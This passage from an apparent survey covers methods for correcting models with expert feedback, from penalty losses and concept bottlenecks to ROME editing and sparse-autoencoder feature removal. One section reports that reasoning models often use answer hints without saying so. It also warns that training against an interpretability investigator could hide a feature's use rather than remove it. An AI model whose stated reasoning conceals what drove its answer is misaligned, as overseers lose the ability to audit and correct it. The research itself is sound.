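5. It adds the correction to the training data, retrains the model and returns to step 2, until the model is good enough or the user's time runs out.

Step 4 has three possible cases. If the answer and the explanation are both right, the user does nothing. If the answer is wrong, the user supplies the right one, and CAIPI does not use the explanation. If the answer is right for the wrong reasons, the user marks the parts of the input that should not have counted. The procedure exists for this last case, because someone who only labeled examples would see a correct answer and move on, leaving a data-consistent error uncorrected.

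Step 2 may work against this aim. A model that relies on a shortcut is often confident when the shortcut is present, so a program that looks for examples the model is unsure about may seldom show the user an answer that is right for the wrong reasons. To find shortcuts, the user would also need to see examples the model is confident about.

### Turning an objection into training

CAIPI retrains the model with counterexamples. If the user marks part of an image as irrelevant, CAIPI makes copies of the image that keep the label but randomly vary that part. The marked part then predicts the label less well in the enlarged dataset.

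Suppose a dataset has 100 X-rays with pneumonia, all with a hospital's marker, and 100 healthy ones without it. The marker predicts pneumonia perfectly. The program adds one copy of each image, with the marker present in a random half of the copies. Then 200 images have the marker and 150 of them show pneumonia, so the marker correctly predicts pneumonia 75% of the time. With five copies of each image, this falls to 58%, and more copies bring it closer to 50%, the level of chance, but never all the way.

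Teso and Kersting tested this on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. They added a gray patch to a corner of each picture, and in the training data its shade indicated the type of clothing. In the test data the shade was random, and a network trained without corrections was right only 48% of the time. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The corrections came from a simulated user who marked every patch without mistakes.

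Another way to use an objection is to change what training rewards. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, called the loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the possible answers, and j over the parts of the input, such as pixels. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct answer for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to answer k. The first term is therefore large when the model gives wrong answers. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θᵢ.

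The second term penalizes the model for relying on parts of the input that the person considers irrelevant. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the person has marked part j of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. xₙⱼ is the value of that part, and the derivative ∂/∂xₙⱼ measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if that value changed slightly. Squaring makes the term positive whether they rise or fall. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

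For example, a patient with pneumonia has an X-ray that shows a lung opacity and a hospital marker, each coded as 1. A radiologist has labeled the marker irrelevant. The table compares two simple models that turn a score z into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For such models, the derivative is the marker's weight times (1 − 2p).

| Invented figures, with λ₁ = 1 | Model that uses the marker | Model that ignores it |
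|---|---|---|
| Score z | opacity + 2 × marker = 3 | 3 × opacity = 3 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 95% | 95% |
| First term (wrong answers) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Derivative for the marker | −1.81 | 0 |
| Middle term (wrong reasons) | 3.28 | 0 |
| Probability if the X-ray had no marker | 73% | 95% |

The first term is the same for both models because they give the same answer. The penalty is lower for the model that ignores the marker, so training would move toward that model.

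Ross and colleagues tried the method on tiny colored pictures that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without correction, their network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule. They had to mark about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough if every training step included some of them. The researchers made the marks themselves, and they had designed the pictures and knew both rules.

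Marking even 50 images may be a lot to ask of a physician. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this kind of work in a program that divides outdoor scenes into regions such as sky, trees and buildings. When someone repaints a wrongly classified area, the program applies the same correction to similar-looking areas in other images. The researchers report that this cut the annotation work to between a quarter and a third of what it would otherwise be. The person corrects the program's answers rather than its explanations, and the program would spread a mistaken correction just as widely.

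The penalty is also limited because it can make a model stop using a feature but cannot make the model use it differently. If a physician marked asthma as irrelevant in the pneumonia data, training would push its effect toward zero. She could not use the penalty to make asthma raise the predicted risk, which someone editing a GAM can do.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that a network trained to avoid one wrong reason may learn another. In their tests, the penalty rarely beat ordinary training. They instead ask the expert to mark the part of a picture that should determine its label. For two bird species that differ visibly only in beak size, the mark is a square around the beak. Their method alternates between ordinary training on the labels and a step that brings the network's internal representation of the whole picture closer to its representation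 of the marked part alone.

Sometimes nobody knows which features to mark as ones the network should ignore. Ross and colleagues then suggest training a series of networks, penalizing each for relying on the features that the earlier ones used most. An expert picks the network with the best reasons. This resembles choosing among many good readable models, except that the expert has to judge each network by its explanations of individual answers.

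### A biologist and a plant disease

Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to a real scientific problem and involved a plant biologist. They cut small discs from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They laid the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them on five consecutive days. They took both ordinary color images and hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, including some invisible to people.

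Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet a network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected samples, for which guessing gives 50%). The researchers thought this was suspiciously good and computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which combines how strongly the network's last image-processing layer responds to each region with how much that response affects the answer. The heatmaps showed that for infected samples the network was using the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar around infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the pattern was real, but it would be useless for diagnosing a beet in a field.

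The biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The team used her rule to make a mask for each image and retrained the network with the penalty, applying it to the last image-processing layer instead of the pixels. The heatmaps then stayed on the leaf, and for infected samples they often highlighted the spots. Balanced accuracy fell to 95%. For the network trained on color images, it fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the team tried made that network ignore the background completely.

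The test images still had the telltale agar, so the drop does not mean that the corrected network was worse at recognizing the disease. The team had no images without this problem, so they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value. With the average of the background, the corrected hyperspectral network scored 87% and the original 81%. With the average of the whole image, the scores were 82% and 50%. The correction clearly made the network less dependent on agar, but an artificial background is a poor substitute for leaves photographed somewhere else.

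The biologist's judgment was essential, but she made it only once. The researchers describe the interaction as simulated because she did not go through the loop for each image. Her rule was unusually easy to apply, since software can separate a leaf from its background. A chest tube is harder to exclude because it lies across the part of the X-ray that a radiologist wants the network to examine. The network that Zech and colleagues studied could recognize a hospital from most regions of an image, so covering the marker would not have stopped it.

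### Finding a shortcut in many heatmaps and suppressing it

The team found the beet network's reliance on agar by grouping heatmaps, a technique from Lapuschkin and colleagues' study of the horse pictures. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, computes a heatmap for each of many images and groups similar heatmaps into clusters. If a network recognizes most horses by their shape and others by a tag in the corner, the heatmaps that highlight the tag form their own cluster. A person then looks at a few images from each of a handful of clusters, rather than at thousands of images, and decides whether the highlighted features are a good basis for the network's answers.

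Once she has identified the tag, everyone in the project can treat the images in that cluster as having a tag and the rest as not having one. Labels like these, which record whether each training example contains a suspected shortcut, are called group labels, and several repair methods depend on them.

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods use group labels to locate the shortcut inside the network. Each layer of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A simple classifier learns to separate the points for images with the tag from the points for images without it. The direction from one set of points to the other represents the tag.

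Delzer and Bender describe three versions of ClArC. Projective ClArC suppresses the tag's direction in every image the network processes. In an invented two-dimensional example, the tag's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an image lies at (5, 5). The image's component along that direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the tag's direction. If useful information about horses lies partly in the same direction, the network loses that part too. Augmentative ClArC instead adds the tag's component to images during retraining, so that the tag's presence no longer indicates the answer. Right Reason ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction. This penalty is similar to that of Ross and colleagues, but it can also handle shortcuts that have no particular place in the image, such as an overall tint.

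Counterfactual knowledge distillation needs no group labels. It starts from a counterfactual explanation, an image altered to flip the network's answer. Suppose the network diagnoses pneumonia and the answer flips when software erases the hospital's marker. A person will still see pneumonia in the altered X-ray, so the method adds it to the training data with the label "pneumonia" and retrains the network. If the answer instead flips because the software cleared the opacity from the lung, the new answer is right and needs no correction. This suits a radiologist well, because she only has to diagnose an image. But the software must make the altered image realistic enough to diagnose.

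Delzer and Bender compared several of these methods and found that counterfactual knowledge distillation improved generalization most consistently. They planted the shortcuts themselves by changing how often a known feature occurred with each answer. They ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or very few images lacked it. Their experiments test how well the methods correct a network, but not whether a domain expert would have noticed the shortcut.

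### Networks that answer through named concepts

The methods so far explain a network after training, whereas a concept bottleneck model is designed from the start to be corrected. One part of it estimates the probability that each concept on a list is present in the input. Another part derives the answer from those estimates alone. To build one, people must choose the concepts in advance and provide training examples labeled with them.

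A user can override a concept and see the answer change at once. Suppose a model that detects collapsed lungs computes its score as −3 + 4 × (lung edge visible) + 2 × (no lung markings beyond the edge) + 2 × (chest tube). For one patient without a tube, it estimates the first concept at 0.2 and the second at 0.5, so the score is −1.2 and the probability is 23%. If a radiologist who can see the edge of the lung sets the first concept to 1, the score rises to 2 and the probability to 88%.

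This corrects the answer for one patient but doesn't change the model. To correct the model, someone could set the weight of the chest tube to zero, much as an editor deletes a term from a GAM. Even then, a shortcut may remain in the part of the network that estimates the concepts. If most training images with a visible lung edge also show a tube, the network may use the tube to detect the edge. The screen will still show "lung edge visible", and the radiologist won't be able to see how the network reached that result.

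Other methods use people's corrections to change the network's parameters. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, survey some in which users change which features belong to a concept, or how much a concept counts toward an answer, and the software then retrains the network with an added penalty. More recent editable bottleneck models let a developer withdraw a wrong concept label, a whole concept or some of the training examples. These methods estimate how much the withdrawn items influenced the parameters and adjust them without full retraining. Researchers usually test overrides by replacing the model's concept estimates with the dataset's labels, which simulates an expert who is always right.

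### What giving feedback does to trust

Explanations that a user can follow over time affect her confidence in a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a model that was learning a simple rule about black-and-white pictures. When the students saw only its answers, 35% believed it had learned the rule. The share rose to 65% when explanations showed the model settling on the right rule and fell to 12% when they showed it failing to do so, although the answers were the same each time. Schramowski and colleagues ran a redesigned version with 106 people and again found that wrong explanations reduced trust, even when the model's answers had become perfect. In both studies, the participants watched the model but did not correct it.

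Correcting a model may lower people's trust in it. In a 2020 experiment, Donald Honeycutt, Mahsan Nourani and Eric Ragan had people check a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less than those who did not, and thought it was less accurate, even if it was improving. The researchers suspected that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

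Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, extended that experiment to 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. They repeat the earlier conclusion in their abstract, but the new results support it only weakly. Neither trust nor perceived accuracy differed significantly between people who corrected boxes and people who just judged the answers right or wrong. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes had a worse impression of how the system had changed. Two of the four groups were participants from the 2020 experiment, so this is not an independent replication.

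Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, on a system that classified passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants corrected the list of five words that had counted most, which had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The researchers suggest that correcting a box feels like fixing an obvious mistake, whereas choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion and feels more like teaching the system how they think. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other respects, such as using text instead of images.

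In the text experiments, participants in every group also thought the system had become more accurate, although it had not changed. This result may matter more for correcting models, because a physician could likewise believe that her corrections had worked when they had not. That is a good reason to test a model after each round of corrections instead of asking its users whether it has improved.

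Trust might also affect the corrections themselves. If a model's first few explanations are good, a user may become careless and accept bad ones later. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, looked for such effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first experiment, the box was right in 24 of 40 photographs, with most of the errors coming early for some people and late for others. The second experiment had two sessions, and participants believed the model had been updated in between.

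Within a session, the order of the errors slightly affected how much people agreed with the model, and it had small, inconsistent effects on the accuracy of their corrections. Most corrections were good, but the boxes did not come from a real model, and recognizing a face takes no special knowledge. Deciding which part of an X-ray should count is harder, and a radiologist may get it wrong.

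## The view that experts can direct corrections inside large models

The methods in the previous section correct a neural network by retraining it on people's objections. Some researchers hope to correct large models by finding the part of the network that produces an error and changing only that part. For example, a doctor would describe the error in medical terms, and software would turn her description into a change inside the model. David Bau of Northeastern University helped develop several of the editing methods this would require. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford has described in detail how doctors might use them.

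Large models are hard to correct in the other ways. A language model can have billions of parameters, far too many for an expert to read. Retraining it after every objection would be slow and could change its behavior on unrelated subjects.

### Rewriting one association

Many layers of a neural network multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights to produce another list. *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) treats such a layer as a memory, in which the incoming list is a key and the outgoing list is the value stored for it. A key might represent a snowy road, for example. An edit changes the value for one key while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

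For a layer that only multiplies, the new weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here W is the old table of weights, k\* is the chosen key and v\* is the value it should now return. C summarizes the keys that the layer usually receives. This is a rank-one change, because the added table is a single column multiplied by a single row.

In an invented example with two numbers per list, the old weights return every key unchanged, and we want the key (1, 1) to return (3, 1). The usual keys lie mostly along the first direction, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives Λ = (1.8, 0), which changes the first row of weights from (1, 0) to (1.2, 1.8). The key (1, 1) now returns (3, 1). A common key such as (1, 0) returns (1.2, 0), close to the (1, 0) it returned before. If the formula left out C, that key would return (2, 0).

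The user only has to supply two versions of an image, not these numbers. Santurkar and colleagues took a photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and pasted a snow texture over it. They took the keys from the snowy version and the values from the original, so that the edited layer would treat a snowy road like asphalt. The classifier then did better on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Ordinary retraining on the same altered image did not help. Of 246 standard test images that contained snow, the edited classifier got only three more wrong than before.

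They also removed a shortcut from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP identifies many household objects as iPods if someone sticks a piece of paper on them with "iPod" written on it. The researchers used one photograph of a teapot with such a label, and a copy with the label covered in white, to make the model treat the word as a blank area. This corrected every error on their six test images. Retraining could also correct many of the errors, but it did other damage. For example, a retrained model might associate the word "iPod" with teapots.

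A radiologist could make a similar pair by covering the hospital's marker on an X-ray, but she would have to know that the model relied on the marker. Santurkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the user already knows what is wrong. They add that choosing the edit takes knowledge of the field, because treating snow as asphalt would be a mistake if snow were essential to recognizing something else.

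### Changing a fact in a language model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the same formula to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single layer. To choose that layer, they first traced where the model GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

The researchers ran the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and the model answered "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state had carried the information. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer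 state at the last part of the subject's name recovered as much as 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately.

To change a fact, ROME computes a key by averaging what one of these layers receives at the end of the subject's name over 50 random opening texts. It then searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The formula inserts the key and value into the weights.

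Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements so that the model could not have already learned them. The table gives results for 7,500 of these statements.

| | Prefers the new answer | Also prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still prefers the right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary retraining | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
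| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After researchers edited the model to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine, its output described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit did not also change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine, as edits by some rival methods did.

ROME is a weak tool for the errors discussed here because it changes one statement about one subject, while the asthma rule was a tendency across thousands of patients. Meng and colleagues present it as a way to study how models store facts, not as a practical means of correcting them, and they warn that an edited model will still produce guesses about related facts that are often wrong. An editor who changed the model's statement that the Space Needle is in Seattle would need a separate edit for the reverse statement, that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle.

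### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Someone who edits a road or a fact already knows what to change. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe a method called SHIFT that lets a person find out first. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activity x as a sum:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on the current text. b is a constant, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features at a time. People work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which words become less likely when it is removed.

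SHIFT starts by estimating how much each feature contributes to a classifier's accuracy. If a feature has an activity of 3, and the classifier's error falls by 0.2 for each unit of activity, removing the feature would raise the error by about 0.6. A person inspects the features with the largest effects and decides which are irrelevant to the task. The software sets the irrelevant ones to zero and can then retrain the classifier without them.

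Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so they could not have detected the classifier's reliance on gender with a held-out test from the same data. They found 67 features that mattered to the classifier's output, read each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

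| | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Right for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time. With the features removed, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although it was retrained on the same male professors and female nurses. The researchers also had software choose 55 features using the balanced data. Removing those features gave the same overall accuracy as removing the ones humans chose, but lower accuracy for the worst group (62.9%).

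This is good evidence that a person can repair a data-consistent error by reading a model's internal features, without new labeled examples, but it doesn't show whether domain experts can do the same. Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, and they knew to look for gender because they had created the problem. Anyone can see that gender shouldn't determine a profession, whereas only a physician might know why an asthma feature is misleading. The model, Pythia-70M, was also tiny, with 70 million parameters.

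### The same idea during training

In 2025, Helena Casademunt, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a successor called concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the unwanted features while the model is learning a task, so the model has to learn the task without them. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) applies a similar method to models that read the discharge notes of intensive-care patients and predict who will die within 30 days of leaving the hospital.

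Such notes contain templates, separators and placeholders for deleted names, which may correlate with death for reasons that hold only at one hospital. Mu and Chen used a language model instead of clinicians to label the features. They gave it the ten passages that activated each feature most, and it classified the feature as related to formatting, removed names or something medical. The software suppressed a feature only if all three separate runs classified it as an artifact and unrelated to death.

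In the best case, AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.858, but simply deleting the visible artifacts from the notes raised it almost as much, to 0.855. AUC fell slightly in three of the eight versions in the main comparison. The main reason to remove artifacts is to make models work better at other hospitals, but all the notes came from one institution, so these figures can't show whether it does.

The asthma rule would also have passed this filter, because a feature for asthma is plainly medical and the language model would not have been likely to label it an artifact. Palliative care was among the features that most raised the predicted risk of death, and patients often receive it because doctors already expect them to die. A clinician would have to decide whether using this feature is a fault, which depends on what the prediction is for. Mu and Chen call for clinicians to review the suppressed features,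 some of which may carry useful medical information.

### Storing an expert's reasons

Experts usually have reasons for rejecting an answer, but the methods so far make little use of those reasons. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It lets the user give the right answer along with a list of facts that lead to it.

ReasonEdit does not change the model's weights. It pairs each fact with the parts of the image that show it, which either the user or the model can pick out, and stores the pair in a codebook. When someone asks a new question, ReasonEdit compares the question and image with the stored entries. It adds the facts from the five nearest entries to the question, unless the nearest is too far away to be relevant. To measure distance, it combines the model's internal representation of the image with a separate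 representation of the text, because using either alone retrieved the wrong facts.

Qiu and colleagues tested four models on errors the models had made. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, which had made 7,139 errors on a dataset of everyday photographs. The two rival methods also received the written reasons.

| Share of answers that were right | Unedited | Retraining | GRACE (stored edits) | ReasonEdit |
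|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected question | 0% | 61% | 99% | 98% |
| The same question about a similar image | 11% | 55% | 89% | 97% |
| A new image showing the facts the model had missed | 33% | 58% | 76% | 95% |
| A question about one of the stored facts | 58% | 44% | 61% | 79% |
| Unrelated questions it had answered correctly | 100% | 35% | 90% | 100% |

The third row matters most here because it suggests that giving a reason can correct cases beyond the one that prompted it. ReasonEdit also kept working through more than 5,000 successive corrections, while methods that changed the weights deteriorated.

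The reasons came from people who had annotated the datasets earlier, so nobody corrected a model and saw the result. The paper opens with a dermatology case, but none of its experiments tested medical expertise. The original fault remains in the model and can return whenever the software fails to find the right entry.

### A doctor's conversation with the model

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes combining reading and editing a model in one system that an expert would control through conversation. The paper is a research agenda from January 2026, with no experimental results. The system would have a target model, which the doctor uses; an investigator model, which reads the target's internal activity and answers questions about it; and an agent, a language model that runs the editing tools.

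The main example is a patient who complains of fatigue. It would go roughly like this:

1. The target model suggests iron deficiency, and the doctor asks why.
2. The investigator reads the target's activity and reports that it linked fatigue to iron deficiency because the condition is common in the patient's age group and fits the other symptoms.
3. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different or another condition is more likely. She says that the assumption does not apply.
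4. The agent turns her objection into a hypothesis about which features or parameters encode the assumption, and tests it.
5. It tries several ways of editing the model on a separate set of cases, compares how well each corrects the problem and what else each changes, and shows the doctor its choice for approval.
6. It changes the weights permanently, tests the edited model and reports back. The model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients.

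In Barez's plan, the doctor's correction would improve the model for all later patients from that group. Her objection may add information missing from the training data, as the physicians' account of asthma did.

Researchers would train the investigator on cases where they know the right answer. For example, they might instruct the target model to respond as Harry Potter, record its activity, and train the investigator to answer "Harry Potter" when someone asks which persona the model is adopting. Barez argues that we can then trust the investigator on a concept to the extent that its training covered that concept.

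The investigator can also turn an objection into a training signal. In another example, a doctor finds that a patient's hair color influenced a recommendation about surgery and wants the model to ignore it. The agent writes down a question, "Is hair color influencing this decision?", and the desired answer, "No". We can write the resulting loss as

L(θ) = −log P("No" | question, h_θ(x))

where θ stands for the target model's parameters, h_θ(x) is its internal activity on patient x, and P is the probability that the investigator gives to the answer. If the investigator gives "No" a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. At 90%, it is 0.11. Training leaves the investigator as it is and works backward through it to find which changes to θ would lower the loss. The doctor needs no labeled examples, and other developers could reuse her question and answer to train later models.

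Barez would judge the system mainly by whether experts catch more errors with it. Researchers would plant faults in a model, such as a bias against some group of patients, and count how many of these faults doctors notice when given the investigator's explanations, the model's own written reasoning, a heatmap or no explanation. They would also measure how quickly doctors notice the faults and how often doctors reject correct answers. They would judge each edit by how often it corrects the problem in new cases, what else it changes and how long it lasts.

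Another of Barez's examples shows how much would depend on the expert. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. Barez treats this as an error because the model ignored the flight and so missed a more likely explanation, jet lag. But many doctors would think first of a blood clot in the lung, which can cause both symptoms and is more likely after a long flight. A permanent correction toward jet lag would be dangerous for patients with a clot. Barez lists disagreement and bias among experts as unsolved problems, and also notes that several good corrections might interact badly.

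### Why the model's written reasoning may not be enough

A doctor could do without the investigator by asking a language model to write out its reasoning. But Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this chain of thought can be convincing without being the reasoning that produced the answer.

Newer models that write long reasoning before they answer have a similar problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A hint resembles a shortcut, so a doctor who relied on the written reasoning might well miss that a model was using something like the hospital's marker.

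Research in 2026 has turned to what happens inside the model as it writes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examine reasoning that a model writes after it has already settled on an answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues more broadly that the real reasoning happens in the model's internal activity.

But the evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it is not strictly faithful. A model can leave out a hint and still describe other steps it used. And if a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, it has to do part of the computation in the text. The percentages also depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint.

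Barez suggests a check that a doctor could make alone. If the written reasoning contains a serious medical error but the answer is right, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. To be more certain, researchers would have to alter the internal parts that generate the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Barez concludes that experts need explanations based on the model's internals.

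### Whether readings of the internals are faithful

Readings of a model's internal activity can be unfaithful too. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and removing the missed portion from the model's main pathway severely disrupted the model. A person can also read only so much of a model. For one grammar task, the researchers kept the 86 most important parts so that they could label each one, but these accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

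Showing that a feature affects a prediction is easier than showing what the feature represents. Mu and Chen use a quick estimate of how much each feature affects a prediction. On 30 notes, they compared this estimate with the effect of removing each feature, and the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.976). But a feature's name is a guess based on the passages that activate it. Barez gives the example of a neuron that responds to "patient age 72". The neuron might represent age, medical risk or any number above 50. If it represents risk, removing it could stop the model from overweighting age, as the doctor asked, but also stop it from recognizing patients for whom surgery is dangerous.

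This is a difficulty for Barez's claim that successful edits provide the ground truth for explanations, because an edit can solve the doctor's problem even if the explanation behind it was wrong. Barez therefore proposes testing the competing explanations on cases that distinguish between them, such as young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few.

The investigator is itself a language model, so it may answer confidently about concepts its training did not cover, and a doctor has no way to tell when it does. Training the model against the investigator's answers could make this problem worse. In the hair-color example, the loss falls when the investigator's answer is "No", which could happen because the model has stopped using hair color or because its activity has changed in a way the investigator cannot read. Asking the investigator again afterward, as Barez proposes for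 one of the checks, would not distinguish the two. A better test would be to change the hair color in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes, which requires no access to the model's internals.

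## The view that models should be tested, not judged by their explanations

The hair-color check tests a model without explaining it, and some researchers would rely almost entirely on such tests. They think doctors should judge a model as they judge a drug, by what it does for patients, and should not treat a sensible explanation as evidence that it works. Prominent defenders are Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. Grote calls this strategy "reliabilism" in *The Allure of Simplicity*.

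### The reader supplies the reason

In 2021, Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, and that the person reading it supplies the reason. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the lower right lung. A radiologist who sees an opacity there will probably conclude that the network detected it. But the network may have responded to a tube in the same place, or to a texture that one scanner leaves on its images, and the heatmap would look the same. People tend to assume the reason they would have had themselves, which may make the model seem more sensible than it is.

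The same thing can happen with a list of features. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that warns of sepsis and has low blood pressure as an important feature. A doctor may conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, and hurry to treat the sepsis. The list shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Boris Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding".

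A heatmap may not even reliably show which parts of an image the model used. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that researchers concluded heatmaps could not yet validate a model's individual clinical decisions, although some clinics already used them for quality control.

This argument works best against explanations that seem to confirm a good answer, and less well when the explanation points to something that could not be a good reason, like the agar around the sugar beet leaves. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which researchers used heatmaps and altered images to show that some models diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays relied on the letter marking the patient's right side, or on how the patient was positioned.

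The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a seminar Ghassemi gave in 2020, reports that she wants people to use explanations to audit models for flaws and biases. She objects to giving doctors explanations as a reason to trust a model, because she expects explanations to make them trust wrong advice more. She would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to fail, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

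### What people want from interpretability

Another argument is that "interpretability" has no single meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word for at least five aims: trust, knowledge of causes, performance in new settings, useful information for decision-makers, and fairness. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that we can achieve most such aims in other ways, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper, *Against Interpretability*. A hospital can find out whether a model works in a new setting by testing it there, and can check for discrimination by comparing the model's errors across groups of patients. Lipton notes that if "trust" only means confidence that a model performs well, showing that it does is enough.

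Lipton also doubts that simple models are always easier to understand. In a linear model, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. A physician who read the vaccination weight alone could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

But Lipton only partly agrees with the sceptics. He thinks people ask for interpretability when a test score leaves out something they care about, and gives the asthma rule as an example. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), he criticizes researchers who invoke doctors' demand for explanations without asking doctors what they want. He is just as critical of people who dismiss explanations by saying that humans can't explain their own decisions either, because he thinks humans clearly can, though imperfectly.

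A test can answer a question that someone has thought to ask, but it is less obvious that testing can replace an explanation when the aim is to find an error nobody has thought of.

### Medicine without mechanisms

London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of explanation that people now demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue in cancer patients, believing this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials disproved the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who were given large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer more often than the comparison group. London concludes that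 proven accuracy should count for more than a plausible explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths.

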